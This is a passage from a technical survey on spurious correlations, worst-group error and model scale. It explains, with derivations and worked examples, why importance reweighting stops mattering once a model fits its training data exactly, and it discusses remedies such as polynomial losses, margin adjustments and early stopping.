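Increasing model size raised worst-group error only with upweighting. Models trained on the unweighted data had high worst-group error at every size, about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA, although their average error fell as low as 4.2% and 4.6%, respectively. Upweighting reduced worst-group error in small models, but this improvement disappeared as the models grew.

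Simulations helped to identify the cause. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, the best worst-group error was 28.5%, again from a small model, and large models levelled off near 55%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious signal with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. The same happened when the groups were equal in size. Size did harm only if the majority groups were large enough and the spurious feature was at least as informative about its own attribute as the core feature was about the label. (A core feature is one that really determines the label.)

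### Why memorising the exceptions can cost less

The explanation again uses the length of the weight vector. Suppose each input has a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features. In the simplest form of memorisation, the model adds a multiple of one training example's noise vector to its weights. This corrects its output on that example almost without affecting the others, because the noise features act like the minor directions in benign overfitting. If the noise vectors have squared length s, a correction of size r adds r²/s to the squared length of the weights.

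Gradient descent on an unpenalised logistic loss approaches, up to scale, the shortest weight vector that classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least 1. Let the spurious feature be +1 or −1 and match the label in all but a share p of the n examples. A weight of 1 on this feature gives the majority examples a margin of 1. It gives each exception a margin of −1, which must be raised by 2, so correcting the exceptions adds 4pn/s to the squared length.

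Now let the model use the core feature, which equals the label plus noise of variance 1. Many examples in every group then fall short of the margin, and even with the best weight on the core feature the corrections add about 0.46n/s. With 5% exceptions, the spurious solution costs only 0.2n/s and is the shorter one. With 20% exceptions it costs 0.8n/s, and the core feature wins. (These figures leave out the weights on the two features themselves, which matter little when n/s is large.)

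Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this that also covers solutions using both features. With enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least 2/3, while a model without noise features can stay below 1/4. The theorem's conditions are much stricter than those of the rough calculation. At most one example in 2,001 can be an exception, and there must be at least 100 exceptions, so it needs more than 200,000 examples.

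This explanation fits Waterbirds well, where the background alone gives the right label for 95% of the training images. It fits CelebA less well because only about a quarter of the women are blond. Gender alone therefore never makes "blond" the more likely label, and a network can use it only in combination with other cues.

If larger models rely on the spurious feature because it leaves them fewer examples to memorise, then removing majority examples should help, because a model that uses the core feature will have fewer to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On these reduced sets, larger models had lower average and worst-group error than smaller ones. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for the best upweighted model, with about the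 same average error. Upweighting could not achieve this in a large model because, once the model fits every label, the weights on the examples no longer affect the solution that gradient descent approaches.

### A measure of reliance on a spurious feature

The linear theory can quantify how much a model uses a spurious feature and how this depends on the ridge penalty. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) divide each input into a core part x and a spurious part z, each with d features. The label y depends only on x, but z is correlated with x and therefore with y. In their example of a boat on a blue background, the boat is x and the background is z.

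To measure reliance, they replace the core part by an independent one, x̃, while keeping the spurious part, and look at how the prediction f varies with the original label:

C = Cov(f(x̃, z), y).

The example puts a truck in front of the boat's blue background. If the model still leans towards "boat", the background must be the reason. C is zero for any model that ignores z. For a linear model, C is the sum, over all spurious features, of each feature's covariance with the label times the model's weight on that feature.

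C also sets a lower bound on a model's error once the two parts are independent. If predictions and labels both have mean zero and variance 1, the squared error on such data is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). For example, when C is 0.6, the error is at least 0.4. Making the parts independent is a covariate shift, because the label still depends on x in the same way, but it changes the correlations between directions as well as their variances.

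### How a ridge penalty creates reliance

Least squares is unbiased when there is no penalty and there are more examples than features. The true weights on z are zero, so C is zero on average. C is also small for a given training set if examples greatly outnumber features. So a correlation between background and object does not by itself lead linear regression to use the background.

A ridge penalty changes this, because it shrinks the weight on the core feature and leaves part of the label unexplained. The spurious feature can explain some of that part, and two moderate weights are shorter than one large weight. The formula of Bombari and Mondelli depends on the true weights, the covariance of the inputs and the total penalty κ from the earlier sections. In the Gaussian example they use for simulations, the label depends on one core feature of variance 1, with a true weight of 1. This feature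 has one spurious partner with variance v, of which a part b remains when the core feature is known. The formula then simplifies to

C = κ(v − b)/(b + κ(1 + v) + κ²).

C is zero at κ = 0, rises to a maximum at κ = √b and falls back towards zero as the penalty shrinks all predictions.

The table shows the simulated case with d = 400, 2,000 examples, v = 2, b = 0.5 and label noise of variance 0.25. The penalty is per training example, λ/n. The first two results follow from the formulas of Bombari and Mondelli. The last column shows the excess error when the core and spurious parts are independent at test time, using the shifted-error formula of Patil and colleagues.

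| Penalty λ/n | C | In-distribution error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The in-distribution error is lowest near λ/n = 0.1, where C is still rising. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the best in-distribution penalty lies in the range where C increases, provided the core features are uncorrelated with variance 1 and there are enough examples. Meeting their sufficient condition here would take about 230,000 examples, but the pattern already appears with 2,000.

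Using the spurious feature is reasonable as long as boats in the test data also tend to have blue backgrounds, since the background then carries information that shrinkage has removed from the core weight. It does harm after the shift, as the last column shows. The shifted error is lowest near a penalty of 0.035, about a third of the value that in-distribution tuning would select. This small penalty does better than none because it also removes noise from the weights. C can be misleading on its own, since reliance is low in the last row only because the model predicts very little of anything.

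In the 2020 experiments, by contrast, a strong penalty lowered the worst-group error of large models because the training examples were reweighted. Upweighting removes the correlation between background and label from the training objective, so a penalty strong enough to prevent memorisation forces the model to use the bird. Ordinary ridge regression keeps the correlation in its objective. On unweighted data, Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that a strong penalty left the worst-group error about the same or made it worse.

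### What makes a spurious feature easy to use

Two properties of the covariance determine how large C can become. The first is the largest eigenvalue of the spurious part's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which that part varies most. Bombari and Mondelli use this eigenvalue as their measure of simplicity. The pixels of a blue sky vary together, so a few directions hold most of the background's variance, and ridge regression hardly shrinks the weights along them. The second property is the conditional variance of the spurious part given the core part. If it is small, the two parts are nearly interchangeable and hard to separate using the data.

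In the Gaussian example with κ = 0.15, C is 0.23. Doubling v to 4 raises it to 0.41, and doubling b to 1 lowers it to 0.10. But doubling v with b fixed also raises the correlation between the two features from 0.87 to 0.94. If the correlation stays at 0.87, doubling v raises C only to 0.25. Bombari and Mondelli vary v with b fixed in their simulations, so much of the increase they attribute to simplicity may come from the stronger correlation.

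Their test on photographs has a similar weakness. They took the 10,000 boats and trucks in CIFAR-10, treated the central 22 by 22 pixels as the core part, and added increasing amounts of noise to the surrounding pixels. The more the strongest direction dominated the background, the larger C was and the lower the in-distribution loss, as the theory predicts. But noise makes the background both less simple and less predictable from the object, so the experiment does not show which change mattered.

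### Why a wide model acts as if it had a penalty

On coloured zeros and ones from MNIST, C for linear regression followed much the same pattern as in the Gaussian case. It was near zero with a very small penalty, rose until λ/n was about 10 and then declined. According to the paper's appendix, the colour matched the digit in about 93% of the training images, although one figure caption implies 98%. For a two-layer network with more parameters than examples, C stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty, both on the coloured digits and on the boats and trucks.

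Bombari and Mondelli explain this with random features. As the earlier analysis of width showed, the nonlinear part of an activation function acts like a ridge penalty. Their theorem adds that the prediction of a very wide random feature model matches that of a ridge regression at almost any single test input, including inputs from another distribution. Earlier results matched only the average errors, which would not have been enough to carry C over. With N random features, 2d inputs and an explicit penalty λ/n, the effective penalty per example is

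(2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/(μ₁²N)) × (λ/n),

where μ₁² is the strength of the linear part of the activation function and μ̃² that of the rest. The first term remains when λ is zero.

For the S-shaped activation tanh, μ̃²/μ₁² is roughly 0.1. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, the first term is then 0.04, which the paper rounds to about 0.05. By the table above, a penalty of 0.05 gives C = 0.16, so a random feature model with no explicit penalty relies noticeably on the spurious feature. A nearly linear activation with a ratio of 0.01 has an effective penalty of about 0.005 and a C of about 0.02. In simulations with 20,000 random features, C was likewise clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the nearly linear one.

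The theorem compares a wide nonlinear model with linear regression on the same inputs. It does not imply that doubling the size of an already wide model makes the problem worse, because the first term does not contain N and the second shrinks as N grows. More training examples also reduce the first term, which would be 0.004 with 20,000 examples instead of 2,000. The result assumes an odd activation function, which excludes the ReLU used by the network in the experiment.

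### Simple features come first in training

In the linear theory, every feature is equally easy to represent, but in a deep network the core feature is often a complicated function of the pixels and the spurious feature a simple one. Simplicity bias then favours the spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove this for a two-layer ReLU network trained by stochastic gradient descent.

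Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is minus the product of the first two, a version of the exclusive-or function. The third number agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. It is therefore correlated with the label, but neither of the first two is on its own, so a network with small initial weights gets almost no useful gradient from those two.

The weights on the third number therefore grow exponentially fast at first. Soon the network classifies the majority examples correctly by a wide margin, and they add almost nothing to the gradient of the logistic loss. At a margin of 5, for instance, an example contributes less than 1% of the largest possible gradient. Only the rare exceptions still push the network towards the product. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that if the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d, accuracy tends to 100% on the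 majority and to zero on the exceptions. This happens with a number of examples that would be enough to learn the product if the third number were uninformative.

Training uses fresh examples at every step, so the network has no training set to memorise. A network can therefore come to depend on a shortcut without fitting its training data exactly or having excess parameters. The theorem covers only extreme correlations. When the share of exceptions stays fixed, simulations suggest that the network eventually also learns the product, in separate hidden units, but keeps the shortcut.

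For very wide networks whose features barely change, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition for the shortcut to come first:

(strength of the spurious feature) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the core feature),

where α is the share of majority examples. At 95% the factor is 0.9, so the spurious feature must be more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core one to come first. At 60% it must be more than five times as strong. In a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the outputs for backgrounds alone settled much sooner than those for birds alone. The condition concerns only the start of training, and as Marty and colleagues found, the feature a network ends up with also depends on the amount of data.

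*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that trained classifiers can rely almost entirely on very simple cues, such as the brightness of a background or the opacity of a watermark. The researchers had tuned the models on validation data that contained the same correlation between cue and label, so tuning favoured models that used the cue.

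### Pretrained models with balanced classes

Sagawa and colleagues trained models from scratch or on fixed features. Most later practice fine-tunes all of a pretrained network, and in this setting larger models often do better on the worst group. Pham and colleagues found in 2021 that size did no harm in pretrained models. LaBonte and colleagues argue that even this finding was too pessimistic, because the classes were unbalanced.

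They fine-tuned image networks with 3.4 to 88 million parameters on Waterbirds and CelebA, and language models with 4 to 109 million parameters on CivilComments and MultiNLI. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of identity groups. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences relate, and the spurious feature is the presence of negation words. They balanced only the classes, such as blond and non-blond, which requires no group labels. They also trained for longer than usual so that the results would include any harm from overfitting.

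With a suitable balancing method, worst-group accuracy rose with model size by up to 12 points among models that fitted every training label, and by up to 40 points among models that did not. On Waterbirds and CelebA, it kept rising well after models became large enough to fit every label. On CivilComments it fell slightly after that, and on MultiNLI no model fitted every label. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger models did no better on the worst group and sometimes did worse.

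Which method works depends on the group sizes. Blond men are part of the small class in CelebA, so discarding images from the large class keeps every blond man and raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%. Repeating images from the small class instead shows the network the same 1,387 men repeatedly, and its accuracy on new blond men collapsed during training. In Waterbirds, discarding images from the large class leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which lowered worst-group accuracy. Discarding some images from the large class and repeating those from the small one gave the best result there, 81.1%.

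These experiments do not refute the earlier ones. Pretraining probably makes the core feature easier to use, which in the terms of the 2020 analysis means that a model using that feature has to memorise fewer examples. LaBonte and colleagues offer a similar guess for Waterbirds and CelebA but leave open why the datasets differ. On CelebA, an older family of pretrained networks did not improve with size even when the classes were balanced.

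### Larger vision-language models

Vision-language models learn from pairs of images and captions, and users can apply them to new classification tasks without further training. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), the largest recent test, compared 194 such models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Besides CelebA, it used UrbanCars, in which a model must tell city cars from country cars. The background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may each be typical of the other class. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, and with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

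| | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often also trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on average, and lower in 16 pairs. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but higher in 12 pairs and lower in 13. A few large drops must account for that average, so the result is better evidence that size does not reliably help than that it reliably harms.

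Training data made more difference. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion pairs averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Other differences between the two sets of models may explain part of this gap. Accuracy on ordinary images predicted worst-group accuracy poorly. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

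Unlike the networks of 2020, many of these models were trained on more pairs than they have parameters. Memorising the exceptions is therefore a less plausible explanation, but a bias towards simple features could still apply.

### When a preference for few features is enough

A learner that prefers rules with few features should have less room for shortcuts. Aaronson and colleagues state conditions under which such a preference guarantees success after a shift. Suppose the true rule uses at most k of p features, and the learner picks any rule that uses at most k features and fits all m training examples. Let D be the VC dimension of the rules available for a fixed choice of k features. If m is at least a constant times

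((D + k log p)/ε) × log(1/(δε)),

then with probability 1 − δ the chosen rule has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. It has the same error on every test distribution that agrees with the training distribution on the features used by either rule. The other features may change in any way.

The result holds because whether the two rules disagree on an input depends only on the features they use. If the joint distribution of those features stays the same, so does the probability of disagreement. The term k log p grows slowly with the number of features searched, p. For k = 5, it is about 35 with a thousand features and 69 with a million.

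The training and test distributions must match on more than the true rule's features, because the learned rule may also use a feature that never varied in training, like the red pixel in the photographs of cats and dogs. An approximate match is enough if any sizeable event involving the relevant features is at least r times as likely in training as at test time. The required sample size then grows roughly as 1/r. Aaronson and colleagues also extend the result to noisy labels and to rules that depend on a few combinations of features. For combinations, the bound on the sample size grows in proportion to p.

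The guarantee does not fully cover spurious features. If the background matches the label in every training image, a rule that uses only the background is as sparse as one that uses only the bird. Once that pairing breaks, the joint distribution of the two features has changed, so the theorem no longer applies. Sparsity excludes rules that use a shortcut and memorise the exceptions through many other features, but it does not distinguish between two simple rules that always agree in training. The minimum-norm interpolator does not favour sparse rules in any case, since it spreads weight over correlated features.

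Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained linear classifiers on data from California, using a penalty on the sum of absolute weights that sets many weights to exactly zero, and tested them on data from Texas.

| Features used | Accuracy in California | Accuracy in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
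| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaked at about 100 features and then fell, but accuracy on held-out data from California showed almost no sign of this decline. The number of features may not be the main cause. Most of the drop occurred between 604 and 702 features, where the count hardly changed but the regularisation penalty became a thousand times weaker, which allowed much larger weights. The classifiers also had about 65,000 training examples for 711 features, so none was over-parameterised.

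## Why reweighting the training data often fails in models that fit it exactly

When Sagawa and colleagues gave small groups extra weight in the training loss, the worst-group error fell in small models but not in large ones. This was a form of importance weighting, the standard statistical correction for a known shift, which weights each training example by how much more common it is at test time than in training. The weights affect which training errors a model reduces at the expense of others, but a model that fits every training example has no training errors left to reduce.

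### What importance weights correct

Under covariate shift, the weight of an input x is its density ratio, p_test(x)/p_train(x). Kimura and Hino (2024) show in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that the expected weighted loss on the training population then equals the expected loss on the test population, because averaging over the training population multiplies each weighted loss by p_train(x), which cancels the denominator. If a shift changes only how common each class or subgroup is, each example's weight is the test share of its class or subgroup divided by the training share.

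Suppose 90% of the training patients come from a hospital where the label is always 0, and 10% from one where it is always 1. A model that can predict only one number for all patients minimises squared error by predicting 0.1. If half the test patients come from each hospital, the weights are 0.56 for the first hospital and 5 for the second, and the weighted fit is 0.5. This lowers the mean squared error on the test population from 0.41 to 0.25. Because this model cannot fit both hospitals, the weights determine how its error is divided between them. A model that can tell the hospitals apart predicts 0 for one and 1 for the other, whatever positive weights are used.

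Large weights also make a fit unstable when the sample is small. Kimura and Hino describe two common ways to even them out, both of which introduce some bias. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, so that a power of 1/2 turns the weight of 5 into 2.2. The other caps the weights by replacing the training density in the denominator with a mixture of the training and test densities.

### Why the weights drop out of an exact regression fit

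With positive weights, a weighted sum of squared errors is zero exactly when every error is zero, so all interpolating models have the same weighted loss. Weighted and unweighted gradient descent also reach the same one of these models when started at zero, the minimum-norm interpolator, because both only add combinations of the training inputs. In weighted kernel ridge regression, each training point has its own penalty nλ/w(xᵢ), but these penalties all vanish when λ = 0, so the weights again have no effect.

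*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves the same for weights that change during training. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary unweighted training. The result covers most versions of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst case in a set of possible test distributions. Group DRO, for example, repeatedly raises the weight of the groups on which the model currently has the highest loss. Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model with 784 parameters on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. Ordinary training, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

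### Why classifiers approach the maximum-margin boundary

Classifiers usually minimise a logistic or exponential loss, which is never zero, so the example weights affect every training step, but their influence on the decision boundary fades. An example's margin is its label, +1 or −1, times the model's output. The exponential loss is e^(−margin), and the logistic loss is nearly the same when the margin is large. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameter vector increases all the margins and lowers the loss, so gradient descent lengthens the vector without limit.

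Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of this vector converges to the maximum-margin solution, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because, as the vector grows, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the exponential loss, whatever fixed weights the examples have. Suppose one example has a margin of 1 per unit of the vector's length and a weight of 1, and another has a margin of 1.5 and a weight of 100. When the vector has length 5, the second example contributes about eight times as much loss as the first. At length 20, the first contributes about 220 times as much as the second.

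Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, repeat a simpler argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 100 has the same effect on the loss as including 100 copies of it. The copies all lie at the same point, so adding them does not move the boundary that lies farthest from its nearest points.

### A weight of 100 on one of two points

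Take one positive example at +1 with weight 100 and one negative example at −1 with weight 1. A model with slope w and threshold θ outputs w(x − θ), and its weighted exponential loss is

100 e^(−w(1 − θ)) + e^(−w(1 + θ)).

For a given slope, this is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

θ = −ln(100)/(2w).

The table also shows how long gradient descent takes to reach each slope when it starts from zero and takes very small steps. Training time is again the step size times the number of steps.

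| Slope w | Best threshold | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.46 | about 7 |
| 10 | −0.23 | about 1,100 |
| 100 | −0.023 | about 10⁴² |

The weight moves the threshold towards the negative example, so the model assigns more of the line to the positive class. In effect, the weight adds a constant of about 2.3 to the output. As the slope grows, this constant shifts the threshold less, and the threshold approaches zero, the midpoint between the examples, where it would have been without weights.

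However, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance from this direction generally falls as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, while the loss falls as 1/t. Halving the distance therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps. They also point out that the maximum-margin limit is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can converge to a different limit. The theorem alone therefore does not settle whether the weights on the training examples still matter when a practitioner stops training a network.

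### Experiments with weights of up to 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training a convolutional network for 1,000 passes on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog images from CIFAR-10, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, that share had no clear relation to the weights for most of the ratios.

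The networks also largely agreed on individual images. After a majority vote over nine random starts for each weighting, on average 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label. Among single networks with the same weighting but different random starts, the figure was 78%. Voting removes random variation, which somewhat raises the first figure, but the comparison shows no sign that the weights moved the boundary much.

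When every image clearly belongs to one class, the best prediction is the same whatever the class weights, so Byrd and Lipton also tested a case where the weights should matter. They flipped 5% of the labels in each class, which gave an image that looks like a dog a 5% chance of being labelled a cat. With a weight of 256 on cats, the best weighted prediction for every image is then "cat". The network still fitted the whole training set, including the flipped labels, and the weights again had little effect on its predictions.

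BERT, a language model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, behaved in the same way, but the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. The experiments show that the effect of the weights fades with long training, but it could still be considerable in ordinary use, where practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes.

When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class from the training set, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. Giving one photograph a weight of 10 does not replace ten different photographs, because each of those constrains the boundary at a different point.

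Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theory of the early effect. For a linear model on separable data, they bound the distance from the maximum-margin direction by a constant times

(log n + D + M)/(γ log t),

where γ is the largest achievable margin and M limits how extreme the weights can be. D measures how far the weights are from those that the maximum-margin solution itself implicitly puts on the examples. In the two-point case, D is 0 for equal weights and about 1.6 for weights of 100 and 1. Weights thus change how fast training approaches the limit but not the limit itself. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra weight on examples near the boundary speeds up training. This is a different purpose from correcting a shift, and it can call for different weights.

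If no linear boundary separates all the data, the weights do permanently affect the part of the solution that concerns the inseparable examples. The same was true of the single-number model of the two hospitals, which also could not avoid some errors.

### How general the result is

Zhai and colleagues extend the argument from linear models to very wide networks trained with squared error. If the example weights settle at positive values and the step size is small, the predictions of the weighted and unweighted networks converge as the width grows. Their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to the inverse fourth root of the width, so halving the bound requires a network 16 times as wide. A small ridge-type penalty does not change this much. If training still brings the squared loss below ε, the remaining gap is of order √ε.

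The paper concludes that progress requires either methods other than reweighting or new loss functions under which the weights keep their effect. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The examples keep positive weights. Discarding part of a large class sets some weights to zero, which removes constraints from the problem.
- Training continues until the model fits the data almost exactly.
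- The network is so wide that its features barely change. An ordinary network could learn different features early on, while the weights still matter, and then keep them.
- With the logistic loss, the result for networks needs a penalty. Without one the parameters grow without limit, and the linear approximation behind the proof breaks down.

The theorem also assumes that the training examples and the starting point are fixed. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the examples through data augmentation or the starting point through pretraining, because both affect which exact fit gradient descent reaches.

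### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues blame the exponential tail of the usual losses, not over-parameterisation. They replace it with a polynomial one, so that the loss at a large margin m falls roughly as 1/m^α. Doubling every margin then divides every example's loss by the same factor, 2^α. The relative importance of the examples stays the same as the weight vector grows, and a weight of 100 keeps its force. On separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises

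Σ wᵢ/(margin of example i)^α

among weight vectors of length 1, where wᵢ is the weight of example i. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, had already located the divide: a large family of losses with tails lighter than any polynomial leads to the maximum-margin direction, and losses with heavier tails do not.

Lai and Muthukumar (2023), in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, make the effect of the weights explicit. Suppose the training inputs are perpendicular and equally long, as they nearly are in data of very high effective rank. With a weight of Q on the minority examples and a polynomial loss of degree m, the final classifier points in the same direction as a minimum-norm interpolator of adjusted labels. The adjustment multiplies the minority labels by

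Q^(1/(m+2)).

If the intercept counts as a second feature, the two-point example has inputs (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and meets this condition exactly. With Q = 100 and m = 1, the positive label becomes 4.6 times as large as the negative one, and the threshold settles at −0.65. It settles at −0.52 for m = 2 and at −0.19 for m = 10. A larger m makes the loss's tail lighter, which brings the threshold closer to zero, where it ends under the exponential loss.

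Lai and Muthukumar's formula also helps to explain a surprising recommendation from Wang and colleagues, who study two clusters in high dimensions, with τ times as many majority as minority examples and a balanced test population. The usual minority weight would be τ, but in their theorem for α = 1 it is about τ³. By the formula, this weight makes the minority labels τ times as large. With it, the test error can go to zero where the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more, which in this setting means that the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least a quarter of the minority class.

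Wang and colleagues also trained networks on 5,000 cats and 500 dogs, and on a small sample of CelebA portraits whose four groups ranged in size from 33 to 1,446 images. All the networks fitted their training data exactly. Weighted polynomial losses gave test accuracies up to 9 points higher than weighted cross-entropy, and raising the weights to a power above 1 improved accuracy further. For the cats and dogs, training was stable only up to a power of 3/2, which turns a weight ratio of 10 into about 32, far below the 1,000 that the theorem suggests.

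### Changing the margins directly

A more direct remedy demands a larger margin for the minority class. Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, compare three ways to adjust the logistic loss of an example with margin m:

ω log(1 + e^(ι − Δm)).

Here ω is an ordinary weight, ι is an additive adjustment and Δ is a multiplicative one, and each can differ between classes. At large margins, ι only multiplies the loss by e^ι, so it acts as another weight and its effect fades as that of ω does. Δ scales the margin, so with Δ = 0.1 for the minority class and 1 for the majority, a minority example needs a margin of 10 to reach the loss that a majority example has at a margin of 1.

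Kini and colleagues prove that as the weight vector of a linear model grows, its direction approaches a maximum-margin solution with exactly this ratio of margins. In the two-point example, the threshold would converge to −0.82. They also trained linear classifiers on 100 artificial examples, 10% of them from the minority class. Once the models could separate the training data, the multiplicative adjustment gave a lower error averaged over the two classes, while the additive one did no better than an ordinary maximum-margin classifier.

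The multiplicative adjustment underweights the minority class at the start of training. When all outputs are zero, the gradient of an example's loss is proportional to Δ, so a minority class with Δ = 0.1 counts only a tenth as much as the majority. Additive adjustments can offset this before they lose their effect, so Kini and colleagues combine the two in their vector-scaling loss.

These adjustments need careful tuning. On the cats and dogs, Wang and colleagues found that the vector-scaling loss reached 58.6% accuracy with settings from the published ranges. A wider search added about ten points, putting it two points ahead of their polynomial loss, though the confidence intervals overlapped. On CelebA the two losses did about equally well, but when each was combined with distributionally robust optimisation, the polynomial loss's worst-group accuracy was 8 points higher. Ordinary cross-entropy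 on a balanced subset of the data was highly competitive throughout.

### Penalties and smaller trained parts

A penalty on the squared parameters stops the slope from growing, which preserves some of the effect of importance weights. Suppose the penalty in the two-point example is μ/2 times the sum of the squared slope and squared intercept. The threshold is then −0.45 for μ = 0.1, −0.26 for μ = 0.001 and −0.18 for μ = 0.00001. The importance weight is 100 in all three cases, so its effect depends on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to the shift.

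Byrd and Lipton found that penalising the squared values of a network's weights restored some of the class weights' influence, but they knew of no principle for choosing a penalty strength that would produce the intended correction. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, restored none, probably because it does not stop the network's weights from growing. The class weights also kept some effect after 1,000 passes through the training data in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network. Removing the normalisation eliminated this effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism.

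Zhai and colleagues' result implies that a penalty helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the training fit. This agrees with experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, in which only strong penalties improved the performance of large reweighted models on the worst group.

Training fewer parameters can also keep a model from fitting the data exactly. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weights for retraining only a network's last layer when there are more examples than trained parameters. Such a layer usually cannot fit every label, so the loss weights again determine which errors it makes.

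### Why reweighting works early in training

Stopping early keeps the slope small without a penalty. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small convolutional network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without reweighting, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by about step 150, and the two rare digits apart around step 183. With each class's loss weighted in inverse proportion to its frequency, the network had progressed evenly on all four digits by step 70.

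Their explanation uses a two-layer linear model with squared error, in which each training example has its own freely adjustable features. As in the linear networks discussed earlier, the model learns each distinction in a time inversely proportional to its strength in the training labels. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the distinction between common classes is √R times as strong as that between rare ones. The delay between the first distinction learned and the last, as a multiple of the time taken by the first, is

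√R − 1.

With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency, the delay is

√2 × √(R + 1)/(√R + 1) − 1,

which never exceeds 0.41. For R = 100, the weights reduce it from 9 to 0.29. Both versions end at the same solution, so only the order of learning differs.

By the same formulas, weights inversely proportional to the full frequency would overcorrect, and at R = 100 the model would learn the rare distinction ten times as early as the common one. The MNIST network was trained with these stronger weights, using Adam and cross-entropy, and showed no such reversal in the main experiment. The theory covers neither Adam nor cross-entropy, so it is better evidence for why weights help early than for how large they should be. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also leave the dynamics of test error to future work.

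Early stopping requires a way to choose when to stop training. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best weighted accuracy on held-out data, which improved results with both cross-entropy and their polynomial loss. This requires knowing the shift well enough to weight the held-out examples, and having enough of them from the rare groups. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on real applications in which reweighting methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping.

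## Model scale and shifted accuracy in trained networks

Reweighting loses its effect once a model fits every training label, and much of the theory in the earlier sections also assumes an exact fit. Not all current models fit their training data exactly, so the theory applies more closely to some than to others.

### Which models fit their training data exactly

Fine-tuned models often fit their training data exactly, because the dataset is small, the model is large and training passes over the examples many times. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 image classifiers on satellite photographs, some with clean labels and others with labels corrupted with probability 0.5. Some networks reached 100% training accuracy even with the corrupted labels. The results on memorised noise and on example weights that lose their effect are therefore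 fairly directly relevant to fine-tuning, although fine-tuning also changes the network's features.

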